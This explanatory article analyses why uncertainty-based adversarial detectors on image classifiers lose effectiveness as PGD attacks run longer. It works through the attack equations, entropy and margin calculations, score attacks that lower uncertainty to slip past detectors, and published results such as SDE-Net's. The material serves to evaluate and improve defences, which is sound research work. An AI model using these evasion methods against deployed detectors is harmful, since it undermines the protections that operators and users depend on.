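# Why uncertainty-based adversarial detectors degrade under stronger iterative attacks and higher-dimensional inputs

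## What is an uncertainty-based detector, and when has it degraded?

An uncertainty-based adversarial detector rejects an input when a classifier's prediction for it is not confident enough. It is meant to catch adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify them. The detector computes an uncertainty score from the model's output. If the score is above a threshold, the system withholds its answer or passes the input to a person, and otherwise it keeps the prediction.

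Researchers usually test these detectors on image classifiers. Many detectors separate attacked inputs from clean (unperturbed) ones fairly well when the attacker takes a single step, but much worse when the attacker takes dozens. *SDE-Net* (Kong, Sun and Zhang, 2020) reports that this decline came sooner on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, than on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

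### How the attacks work

An MNIST image has 28 by 28 grey pixels, so a classifier's input x is a list of 784 numbers. The classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each of the ten digits. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum to give ten probabilities. Training adjusts the weights θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the true class y. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes x to raise the same loss. The attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to x, so most tests give the attacker full access to the model (the "white-box" setting).

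The radius ε caps the change. Most experiments measure it in the maximum norm, written ℓ∞, under which the attacker may alter every pixel but none by more than ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which spends the whole allowance in one step:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

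For each pixel, the gradient shows whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of that effect, so each pixel with a nonzero gradient changes by exactly ε. Attackers then clip the result to the valid pixel range, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains.

FGSM, a one-step attack, can leave a model unsure or make it very confident in its mistakes, depending on the network and the radius. With a radius of ε = 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1, Goodfellow and colleagues made a shallow softmax classifier misclassify 99.9% of MNIST test images at an average confidence of 79.3%. A deeper maxout network misclassified 89.4% of them at an average confidence of 97.6%.

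FGSM extrapolates from one gradient, taken at the clean input. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, and a single full-sized step can end somewhere mediocre. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here t counts the iterations, α is the step size and S is the set of allowed changes. If a step leaves the allowed region, the projection Π moves the result to the nearest point inside it. Under the maximum norm, the projection clips each pixel separately. For example, if ε = 0.3, a pixel that began at 0.40 must stay between 0.10 and 0.70, so the projection clips 0.71 to 0.70. FGSM is the special case that starts at the clean input and takes one step with α = ε.

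Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. They started each run at a random point inside the allowed region and, on MNIST, took 40 steps of size 0.01 at ε = 0.3. Forty such steps can move a pixel by 0.4, which exceeds the radius, so extra iterations hardly extend the attacker's reach and mainly allow a more thorough search of the same small region. Mądry and colleagues also found that the loss plateaus after a small number of iterations, and that runs from different random starts end at different points with similar losses. It is therefore not obvious why a detector should keep degrading after dozens of steps.

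When a classifier averages the predictions of several models, the attacker has to choose which gradient to follow. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) attack the loss of the averaged prediction, using ten sampled models at every step. For the usual convex losses, averaging the gradients of the models' separate losses gives a weaker attack, which makes the detector look better than it is.

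### Scores that a detector can threshold

The simplest score is one minus the largest softmax probability. It needs only an ordinary network, and researchers have long used it as a baseline for spotting unusual inputs. Its limitation is that it ignores how the remaining probability is spread. Predictive entropy takes the whole distribution into account:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and with ten classes it reaches its maximum of 3.32 bits when all are equally likely. Two predictions can have the same largest probability but different entropies. If a model puts 50% on each of two digits, the entropy is 1 bit, but if it puts 50% on one digit and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, the entropy is about 2.6 bits.

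Neither score can tell an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. A scrawl halfway between a 3 and a 5 is ambiguous, and more training data would not settle it; this is aleatoric uncertainty, the part that a model attributes to noise or ambiguity in the data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and it appears as disagreement between models that all fit the training data. With several plausible models θ to hand, the entropy of their averaged prediction splits exactly in two:

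$$\underbrace{H\left(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\right)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[H(p(y \mid x, \theta))\right]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; \theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term averages the entropies of the separate models. The epistemic term is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model: how much one would learn about the label, on average, by finding out which model is right. Two models and two classes are enough to see the arithmetic, in bits:

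| Case | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on an even split | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Disagreement | 90 / 10 | 10 / 90 | 50 / 50 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Agreement on one class | 99 / 1 | 99 / 1 | 99 / 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Total uncertainty is the same in the top two rows, and only the split shows that the models in the second row disagree. The bottom row matters for security because if both models agree on the wrong class, every score is still close to zero and no sensible threshold will catch the input.

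*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) describes total entropy as the most widely accepted measure, but also collects objections to it. One is that the aleatoric term is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the ambiguity under the true model, and depends strongly on which models are included in the average. For a detector, this means that each of these quantities is computed from the input by the models under attack, so none of them is an independent check.

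### Where the several models come from

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. In principle, that distribution is the posterior, the probability of each weight setting given the training data. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a neural network, so methods approximate it in different ways.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples by simulating a long walk through the space of weights. If the walk is long enough, the samples follow the true posterior. HMC is the usual gold standard, but according to Feng and colleagues, it is in practice limited to networks with a few hundred thousand parameters. Variational inference scales to much larger networks. It picks a simple family of distributions, such as an independent bell curve for each weight, and searches for the one closest to the posterior. Even the closest one may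 be a poor match, and Kong and colleagues warn that the method can understate uncertainty.

Monte Carlo (MC) dropout is a kind of variational inference that needs particularly little computation. Dropout switches off random units during training, and MC dropout keeps doing so at test time, so each pass through the network uses a slightly different model. A deep ensemble combines several networks trained from different random starting weights, averaging and comparing their predictions without computing a posterior. Kong and colleagues used five networks and found that adding more helped little.

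Dirichlet-based models need only one network and one forward pass. The network outputs a positive number α_c for each class, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors. The predicted probability of class c is α_c divided by the sum of all the α values, and a larger sum means the distribution clusters more tightly around the prediction. Outputs of (1, 1) and (50, 50) both predict an even split, but their sums are 2 and 100. A low sum indicates uncertainty, as disagreement does in an ensemble. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) trains such a network on both ordinary data and unrelated images, using a flat Dirichlet as the target for the unrelated images.

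### The off-manifold premise

These methods were not designed to detect attacks, but there is a geometric reason to expect them to help. The input dimension is the number of values in an input, which is 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for the 32 by 32 colour images of SVHN. Almost every setting of those values looks like static. Real images occupy a thin, curved surface, which researchers call the data manifold. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which real data vary locally along this surface. Photographs of one cup on a turntable under a dimmable lamp have an intrinsic dimension of two (angle and brightness), however many pixels the camera has. Kong and colleagues named the intrinsic dimension, rather than the input dimension, as the likely reason for the faster decline on SVHN.

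Malinin and Gales set out the premise most fully. A small distortion of a real image will probably push it off the manifold, and a larger one will push it further. A classifier's boundaries between classes extend into the empty space off the manifold, where training has done little to fix their position. An image far from any boundary along the manifold may therefore be close to one just off it, and an attacker can cross there. If the model's uncertainty is high everywhere off the manifold, the attack is harder because the input must change the predicted class and still leave the uncertainty as low as before.

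Malinin and Gales note an exception. Some small changes turn one natural image into another natural image that the model misclassifies. Such an input lies on the manifold, near a boundary between classes, so no detector of off-manifold inputs will flag it. They regard such attacks as unavoidable, since no model can do better than its own error rate on real data.

In all other cases, the argument needs separate support for two claims: that the perturbation moves the input off the manifold, and that the model is uncertain there. Ordinary training doesn't ensure the second, because it lowers the loss only on the training images. The model's behaviour elsewhere depends on the architecture and chance. Bayesian averaging is supposed to fix this, because models that agree on the training data should disagree away from it. But Malinin and Gales concede that it is difficult to choose an approximation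 that behaves this way for networks with tens of millions of parameters. They instead train the model directly to be uncertain on unfamiliar inputs, which covers only the kinds of unfamiliar input included in training.

A further weakness of this premise is that an adversarial example depends on the model, because the attacker built it from that model's gradients. *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* (Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) classes such an input as an intentional anomaly. A photograph of a shoe given to a digit classifier is an unintentional anomaly, and it is the same photograph whichever classifier receives it. Even if a detector flags 99% of random off-manifold points, an attacker does not sample at random and needs to find only some of the remaining 1% within the radius. Good scores on unfamiliar datasets are therefore weak evidence of good performance under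 attack, although the early detectors built on this premise did report successes.

### How researchers score a detector

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean inputs. To evaluate a detector without choosing a single threshold, researchers try all of them and plot the share of adversarial inputs caught against the share of clean inputs wrongly rejected. The area under this curve, called the AUROC, equals the chance that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. For example, if two clean inputs score 0.1 and 0.3 and two adversarial inputs score 0.2 and 0.4, the adversarial input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%.

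AUC-PR, which some papers write as AUPR, is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial, and recall is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags. Random guessing gives an AUC-PR equal to the proportion of adversarial inputs in the test set, so the score is hard to interpret without that proportion.

Feng and colleagues use average selective accuracy instead. This is the classifier's accuracy on the inputs left after the detector rejects the most uncertain ones, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Their test set is half clean and half attacked. If the classifier gets every clean input right and every attacked one wrong, accuracy starts at 50%. An ideal detector rejects all the attacked inputs first, so accuracy reaches 100% at a rejection rate of 50% and stays there. A random detector leaves accuracy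 flat. The worst possible detector rejects all the clean inputs first, so accuracy falls to zero. Feng and colleagues give the averages as 87.5% for the ideal detector, 50% for the random one and 12.5% for the worst.

The two end points are approximate because they treat the rising and falling parts of the curve as straight lines. The ideal accuracy at a rejection rate r is 0.5/(1 − r) until it reaches 100%, so the curve bends, which puts the ideal average nearer 85% and the worst nearer 15%. The lowest averages that Feng and colleagues report are about 15%, so a score that low is best read as total failure rather than slightly better.

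On any of these scales, a result clearly below chance means that attacked inputs tend to have lower uncertainty scores than clean ones. With an AUROC of 30%, the clean input has the higher score in 70% of clean-attacked pairs. Such a detector is worse than none, since it rejects legitimate inputs and lets the attacks through. Reversing the rule to reject inputs with low uncertainty would catch that particular attack, but it would also reject the clean inputs that the model handles best and let through cruder attacks that leave uncertainty high.

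The metrics also differ in how they count failed attacks. Selective accuracy rises when an attacked input keeps its correct label, even if the detector did nothing, whereas standard AUROC does not. Malinin and Gales proposed a joint success rate, which counts an attack only if it both changes the prediction and passes the detector. Feng and colleagues warn that AUROC and average selective accuracy are not comparable, so two papers that both report 70% may be describing quite different detectors.

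### Three meanings of a "stronger" attack

Papers call an attack stronger for three reasons, and a detector can survive one and fail another.

The attacker may run more iterations at the same radius, which sometimes lowers accuracy only modestly. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on PGD examples, a defence called adversarial training, and increasing the attack from 40 to 100 steps lowered its MNIST accuracy only from 93.2% to 91.8%. For a similarly trained network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, increasing the attack from 7 to 20 steps lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%. However, these figures count only wrong labels, and an attack that causes few extra errors may still change the model's confidence in the labels it has already flipped.

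A larger perturbation radius ε gives the attacker more possible images to choose from, and the same MNIST network's accuracy fell sharply soon after ε passed the 0.3 used in training. But a larger distortion can also make an attack easier to detect, because it moves the image further from real data. In Kong and colleagues' FGSM tests on MNIST, every method reached an AUROC of roughly 100% once the perturbation was large. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. Beyond that limit the comparison is no longer meaningful, because high uncertainty about a grey square is correct.

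The attacker may also change the objective. FGSM and PGD as defined above are label attacks, which try only to change the predicted class. A score attack tries to change the uncertainty score that the detector reads, either as well as the label or instead of it. The PGD+ attack of Feng and colleagues uses 40 iterations to change the label and another 40 to lower the uncertainty, within the same radius around the original image. In their tests it beat both 80 iterations on the label alone and a single objective that mixed the two aims. Score attacks can raise the uncertainty as well as lower it. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) applied PGD directly to the uncertainty of Dirichlet-based models at increasing radii, attacking familiar and unfamiliar inputs in separate tests. An attacker who makes familiar inputs look unfamiliar can do damage without causing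 any wrong labels, because the detector then rejects legitimate inputs.

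## What does each further PGD iteration do to the model's confidence?

PGD's steps tend to first raise and then lower a model's uncertainty, even though its objective has no term for uncertainty. This pattern comes from the loss that PGD maximises, and a two-class classifier is enough to show why.

### The loss as a function of the margin

Write z_w for the logit of the wrong class and z_y for the logit of the true one. The logit margin is the difference, m = z_w − z_y, so it is negative while the model is right and positive once the wrong class leads. With two classes, softmax gives the wrong class a probability of σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), the sigmoid of the margin. The true class gets the rest, so the cross-entropy loss is:

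$$L(m) = \log\left(1 + e^{m}\right), \qquad \frac{dL}{dm} = \sigma(m)$$

The slope of the loss is only 0.018 at m = −4, where the model is confidently right. It rises to 0.5 at the class boundary, m = 0, and to 0.98 at m = 4, where each extra unit of margin adds almost a full unit of loss. The attack succeeds once m turns positive, but the loss has no upper limit, so an attack that keeps maximising it also keeps raising the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

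The sign function makes the push steadier. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pixels is σ(m) times the gradient of the margin. Since σ(m) is always positive, it cannot change the sign for any pixel, and PGD takes a step of size α whether the slope is 0.018 or 0.98. If the margin were a linear function of the pixels, every step would raise it by the same amount:

$$\Delta m = \alpha \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

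With more than two classes, the gradient is a weighted sum over the wrong ones:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \, \nabla_x \left(z_k - z_y\right)$$

The weight on each wrong class is its current probability p_k, so the most probable wrong class gets the largest weight. Once that class has nearly all the probability, the attack proceeds as it would with two classes.

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes the cross-entropy as greatest when the model predicts any wrong label with maximal confidence. This is exactly true for two classes. With ten classes, the loss depends only on the probability of the true class, so it is also high when a model splits its probability evenly between two wrong classes, which leaves one bit of entropy. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem,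 2018) produced such inputs on purpose. Its attack raised two chosen classes together and, unlike plain PGD, pushed harder on whichever was behind, and the top confidence stayed at about 60% as the attack continued.

### Entropy over twelve steps

For two classes, the entropy also has a simple form in terms of the margin:

$$H(m) = \log\left(1 + e^{m}\right) - m\,\sigma(m), \qquad \frac{dH}{dm} = -m\,\sigma(m)\left(1 - \sigma(m)\right)$$

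The derivative has the opposite sign to m. Entropy therefore rises while the model is correct, peaks at the decision boundary and then falls, whereas the loss rises throughout. These formulas use natural logarithms, so the two-class maximum of one bit is 0.69 nats.

Suppose that a test set has five clean images with margins m of −6, −5, −4, −3 and −2, and that the attack raises each margin by 1 at each step. In the table, the last column gives the AUROC for all five attacked images against all five clean ones, and the other columns follow the image that starts at m = −4.

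| Step | Margin m | Probability of wrong class | Loss | Entropy (nats) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | 0.02 | 0.09 | 50% |
| 2 | −2 | 11.9% | 0.13 | 0.37 | 82% |
| 4 | 0 | 50.0% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 96% |
| 6 | 2 | 88.1% | 2.13 | 0.37 | 82% |
| 8 | 4 | 98.2% | 4.02 | 0.09 | 50% |
| 10 | 6 | 99.8% | 6.00 | 0.02 | 18% |
| 12 | 8 | 99.97% | 8.00 | 0.003 | 2% |

Entropy here depends only on the distance from the boundary, so an attacked image has higher entropy than a clean one whenever its margin is closer to zero. At step 4, the attacked margins run from −2 to 2, and almost every attacked image has higher entropy than every clean one. At step 8, they run from 2 to 6, which mirrors the clean margins exactly, so entropy cannot separate the two groups. By step 12, they run from 6 to 10, and nearly every clean image has higher entropy than every attacked one. Because attacked images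 can end up with lower uncertainty than clean ones, Schweighofer and colleagues also tested a reversed detector on PGD examples, which treats low uncertainty as the sign of an attack.

From step 7 onwards, the model misclassifies all five images. The detector's AUROC is still 68% at step 7, but it falls to 2% over the next five steps. If a researcher had tested the same detector only at step 4, it would have appeared to work.

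Splitting the uncertainty into its two parts does not prevent the fall, because mutual information, one of those parts, can never exceed the total entropy, as *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) points out. An ensemble's entropy can fall to 0.003 nats only if all its members become confident in the same wrong class, and overconfident networks are one proposed reason for this.

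The example assumes that every step adds the same amount to the margin and that no radius limits the total. Both assumptions favour the attacker, but the same rise and fall appears in real detectors. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* ran PGD label attacks on four Dirichlet-based models and tried to detect them from the spread of the Dirichlet distribution. On MNIST, detection improved and then worsened for all four models as the radius grew. For PostNet, one of the four, the AUC-PR was 57.7% at a radius of 0.1, 90.5% at 1.0 and 50.1% at 4.0. Those tests varied the radius, not the number of steps, but raising either can increase the margin.

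How close PGD comes to constant progress depends on the network's gradients. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares a conventionally trained image classifier with one trained by reinforcement learning. In the conventional network, gradients are large and keep a stable direction, so PGD quickly lifts a wrong logit above the correct one. The paper illustrates the result with a three-class output of 1%, 1% and 98%, which has an entropy of 0.11 nats. Its example for the reinforcement-learning network is 30%, 30% and 40%, which has an entropy of 1.09 nats, almost the maximum for three classes. The paper plots entropy against the radius, not the number of iterations, so it supports this mechanism but doesn't show how confidence changes at each iteration.

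### What the surplus iterations do

The label usually changes very early in the attack. Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a radius of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255, and PGD needed a median of three iterations to cause a misclassification. Defended networks still classify many more images correctly under attack, but the images that do fail tend to fail almost as quickly. In each of the twelve defended networks they tested, the misclassified images took a median of two or three iterations and a mean of fewer than eight, out of a budget of 1,000.

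Most of those iterations are therefore surplus, but standard code runs them anyway. The PGD implementations in the attack libraries Foolbox, cleverhans and ART do not check whether the attack has already succeeded. If the model misclassifies an image at the third of 1,000 iterations, the other 997 continue to raise the loss on it. Doldo and colleagues treat this as wasted computation, which it is for anyone counting errors, but the extra iterations can determine the result when testing a detector that relies on the model's confidence.

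*Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019) plots the average top logit and its softmax probability over 100 attack iterations, using 1,000 adversarial examples generated for a ResNet-50 with each of two attacks. The probability jumped to about 100% after a couple of iterations, while the logit kept rising.

Their attacks were targeted, meaning that the attacker picks a wrong class in advance and lowers the loss on that class. With two classes this loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which flattens out after the attack succeeds. One of the two attacks, the basic iterative method (BIM), still takes full-size steps there because, like PGD, it uses only the sign of the gradient.

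Softmax probabilities don't show how far such an attack has gone. In 32-bit arithmetic, the larger of two probabilities rounds to exactly 1 once the logit margin passes about 17, and a score of one minus that probability then stays at zero however long the attack continues. Ozbulak and colleagues' 2018 paper shows three altered versions of an arctic fox photograph, and a ResNet-50 labelled all three "radio" with a confidence of 1. Their top logits were roughly 100, 500 and 4,000, whereas no genuine image in the ImageNet validation set exceeded about 52. These attacks had no radius limit beyond the valid pixel range, so the extreme values don't indicate what an attacker can reach within a small radius.

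When Ozbulak and colleagues kept optimising examples against VGG-16 long after its confidence had stopped changing, a growing share of the examples also fooled a ResNet-50. A detector that compares several networks may therefore become less effective during iterations that no longer change the attacked network's confidence.

### Attacks that stop at the boundary

An attacker who stops as soon as the label changes leaves the input close to the peak of the entropy curve. In the worked example, the attack on each of the five images would stop at m = 1, where the entropy is 0.58 nats. The least certain clean image has an entropy of only 0.37 nats, so the detector's AUROC would be 100%, compared with 2% if the attack ran to step 12.

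Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, compared the two choices directly. They used BIM, which amounts to PGD without a random start, in two versions. BIM-A stops at the first misclassification, and BIM-B runs for a fixed number of iterations, well past the point where most images fail. The uncertainty score was the variance of the predictions over 50 passes with MC dropout. The table gives the share of attacked images with a higher score than their clean originals:

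| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| BIM-A (stops at the boundary) | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| BIM-B (runs on) | 60.7% | 4.0% |

BIM-B also made larger perturbations than BIM-A, averaging 2.14 on CIFAR-10 against 0.48 in straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm). Size alone cannot explain the collapse under BIM-B, because FGSM moved the images further still, by 2.74, and raised the uncertainty of most of them. The same holds on MNIST, where FGSM moved images by 6.22 and BIM-B by 5.37. The more likely cause is that an iterative attack recomputes its direction at every step.

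Feinman and colleagues also estimated how densely the training images of the predicted class surround an input in the network's last hidden layer. For 98.8% of BIM-B images on CIFAR-10, this density was lower than for the clean original. By this measure, the attack moved images away from the real data, as the off-manifold premise assumes, but the dropout network was rarely more uncertain about them than about the originals.

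For a few MNIST images, Feinman and colleagues also plotted the density at each BIM iteration. It fell for the true class and rose for the wrong one, and the two curves usually crossed near the iteration when the label changed.

Minimum-distance attacks look for the smallest change that produces an error, so they also tend to end near the boundary. *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2021) describes one such attack, DeepFool. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current image, moves the image straight to the nearest class boundary under that approximation, and repeats if the label has not changed.

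The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack instead minimises the size of the change plus a penalty on the logits. The penalty stops falling once the target class leads every other class by a constant K, so with a small K the attack gains nothing by increasing that lead. With a large K, such as the 40 that Ozbulak and colleagues chose in 2019, the attack can move the input deep into the wrong class. C&W is reputed to be one of the strongest attacks, but it raised dropout uncertainty on 92.9% of CIFAR-10 images in Feinman and colleagues' tests. A good detection score against C&W is therefore little evidence that a detector works against PGD unless the researchers also report K.

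The entropy of a single two-class model peaks exactly at the decision boundary, but dropout variance need not. Tuna and colleagues tested an attack that raises dropout variance until the label changes and then lowers it. It fooled the model on 65.1% of MNIST images, compared with 75.7% when the attack stopped as soon as the label changed. They explain the gap by noting that the variance can peak beyond the boundary, so lowering it before an image has passed the peak moves the image back towards its original class. If a detector uses dropout variance, a few steps after the label changes could therefore make an attack easier to catch before later steps make it harder.

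Stopping early helps the defender, but *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) notes that attackers mostly prefer to keep iterating because this produces more confidently wrong predictions. It also finds that uncertainty tracks the strength of an attack only within a "low confidence window", where the perturbation is just beginning to change the prediction.

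### The limit set by the radius

The worked example let the margin rise for ever, which a real attack cannot do. If PGD starts at the clean image, T steps of size α can move pixel i only so far:

$$\left|x_i^{T} - x_i\right| \leq \min(\varepsilon, T\alpha)$$

The projection keeps each pixel's change within ε, and T steps of size α can move a pixel at most Tα from where it starts. When the attack starts from the clean image, a further iteration can enlarge the perturbation while Tα is below ε. After that, it can only refine a perturbation that could already have reached the ε boundary. In Doldo and colleagues' setting, the boundary is four steps away, so the median image failed before any pixel had moved by more than 3/255. In Mądry and colleagues' MNIST attack, the boundary is 30 steps from the clean image, but Tα doesn't limit the perturbation because their random start means a pixel may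 begin anywhere up to ε away.

When a study increases the number of steps at a fixed small α, it may therefore be increasing the size of the perturbation too. In the worked example, if the margin is linear in the pixels and ε = 6α, the perturbation is complete after six steps. The margin of the image that started at −4 then stays at 2, and the AUROC stays at 82%, however many iterations follow. If ε = 12α, the AUROC falls to 2% before the perturbation reaches its maximum size. In a linear model, nothing changes after step ε/α. If a detector keeps degrading after that, the cause must be curvature. The gradient changes sign at some pixels as the image moves, and recomputing it leads to a more damaging perturbation of the same maximum size.

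In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded the loss at each of 20 PGD steps for small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 grayscale images of clothing. The attack used a random start, a radius of 0.1 and a step size of 0.025. Average loss rose early and levelled off before the run ended. An undefended network mostly failed at the first update, and its loss climbed rapidly.

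After the attack, two adversarially trained networks had average losses of 0.39 and 0.44, which correspond to typical probabilities of 68% and 64% on the true class. The margin never reached zero for most of their images, so the attack would have left them on the rising side of the curve, less certain than before. The study covers one architecture and one dataset, but it shows that the same 20 steps can end on either side of the peak, depending on the network.

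Durgule also found that successive gradients in the undefended network agreed moderately at first and less as the attack went on, which is a reason to doubt that each iteration makes constant progress. In larger networks, Zhou and Patel (2022), in *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks*, found that agreement grew instead, which a detector can use as a trace of the attack. The two results do not strictly conflict, because Durgule measured gradients of the loss and Zhou and Patel measured gradients of a single logit.

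On images that resist the attack, late iterations often make no progress. Doldo and colleagues observed that PGD with a fixed step size tends to return to a perturbation it has already tried. Each step depends only on the current image, so the sequence then repeats. This can happen when the loss peaks just outside the allowed region and the steps land alternately on either side of the best point on its edge. In one CIFAR-10 run, PGD began alternating between two perturbations after 845 iterations, so the model's confidence could take only two values from then on. Stopping at the first repeat eliminated up to 96% of the iterations without changing the measured accuracy. Doldo and colleagues ended each run at its first success, so they did not establish how often PGD also cycles on images that are already misclassified. Such a cycle would stop confidence from rising further.

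## What happened when researchers counted the iterations?

Kong and colleagues introduced SDE-Net at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. They ran PGD against it and six existing uncertainty methods, and plotted each method's AUROC against the number of iterations. On MNIST, all six existing methods fell below 70% after 60 iterations, while SDE-Net stayed above 80% after 100. On SVHN, SDE-Net and every other method except the deep ensemble quickly became overconfident.

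### A network that adds its own noise

SDE-Net starts from a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to the hidden state it receives. Kong and colleagues treat successive layers as successive moments in time and add random noise at each one:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + f(x_k, t)\,\Delta t + g(x_0)\sqrt{\Delta t}\; Z_k$$

Here x_k is the hidden state after k steps, Δt is the step length, and Z_k is a new random draw from a standard normal distribution at each step. The drift network f moves the state towards a prediction, and the diffusion network g sets the amount of noise. As the steps get smaller, the formula approaches a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which gives the model its name. The image classifiers used six steps.

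The diffusion network takes only the starting state x_0, so the noise level for a given image is the same at every step. Leaving the drift aside, the noise accumulated over time T has a variance of g(x_0)²T. Repeated passes through the network give nearly the same prediction when g is close to zero, but the predictions scatter when g is large, which makes their average less confident. For instance, if one of two classes leads by 4 logits, a noiseless model gives it a probability of 98%. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 to that lead lowers the average probability to about 65%.

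The drift network learns from the ordinary classification loss. The diffusion network learns to give low values for training images and high values for noisy copies of them, which stand in for unfamiliar data. Without this training of the diffusion network, SDE-Net's AUROC for telling SVHN images from CIFAR-10 images fell from 97.8% to 93.9%, slightly below the 94.4% of an ordinary softmax network.

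Kong and colleagues made the noisy copies by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 (a variance of 4). If the noise and the attack radius are on the same pixel scale, that is nearly 7 times the PGD radius on MNIST and 32 times the radius on SVHN. The diffusion network therefore learned to recognise images that noise had almost obliterated, but its training did not require it to respond to the much smaller, carefully directed changes that an attacker makes.

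### The six baselines

The simplest baseline thresholds the softmax probability of a single network. The others are MC dropout, a deep ensemble of five networks, a prior network (the Dirichlet-based model of Malinin and Gales) and two Bayesian neural networks. The first Bayesian network, Bayes by Backprop, uses variational inference. The second uses preconditioned stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (p-SGLD), which adds random noise to each training step so that the weights keep moving among plausible settings. It saves some of those settings as approximate samples from the posterior. MC dropout and the two Bayesian networks used 50 samples per image at test time, and SDE-Net used ten.

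The comparison may understate the prior network's performance, because Kong and colleagues trained it on the same noisy copies as SDE-Net. In a separate test on MNIST, they used SVHN photographs as the unfamiliar training data, and the prior network's AUROC for detecting SEMEION digits, a different set of handwriting, rose from 96.1% to 98.7%.

All seven methods worked well without an attack. They classified MNIST with 99.2% to 99.6% accuracy and SVHN with 93.3% to 95.4% accuracy. The models trained on MNIST separated its digits from SVHN photographs with an AUROC of at least 94%, and those trained on SVHN separated its photographs from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of about 90% or more. None of the methods used adversarial training.

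In those tests on unfamiliar datasets, every detector scored inputs by the probability of the predicted class. Kong and colleagues do not name the score for the adversarial test, but it was probably the same one. If so, the test provides little evidence about epistemic uncertainty measured separately. SDE-Net can estimate this uncertainty from the variance of its final state, but here its noise would have affected detection only by lowering the averaged probability.

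### Detection under FGSM and PGD

Kong and colleagues first varied the size of a single FGSM step, then fixed the radius and varied the number of PGD iterations. The table gives their reported AUROCs, or their verbal description where they give no figure.

| Attack | Dataset | Six baselines | SDE-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, large step | MNIST | About 100% | About 100% |
| FGSM, large step | SVHN | About 90%, even at a size of 1 | Approaches 100% |
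| PGD | MNIST | All below 70% after 60 iterations | Above 80% after 100 iterations |
| PGD | SVHN | All quickly overconfident except the deep ensemble | Quickly overconfident |

The FGSM result on SVHN is already a problem for the idea that uncertainty grows as an image moves away from real data. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of size 1 can turn a black pixel white, so the attack wrecks the picture. Yet an AUROC of 90% means that when a wrecked picture was paired with a clean photograph, the model was still more certain about the wrecked one in one pair out of ten. The paper is slightly inconsistent about which methods avoided this. It describes SDE-Net as similar to p-SGLD under FGSM, but also as the only method to approach 100% on SVHN.

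PGD did more damage on MNIST, although the baselines may not have fallen to chance. Even so, a detector with an AUROC just below 70% would have little practical use, because any threshold low enough to catch most attacks would also reject a large share of legitimate digits.

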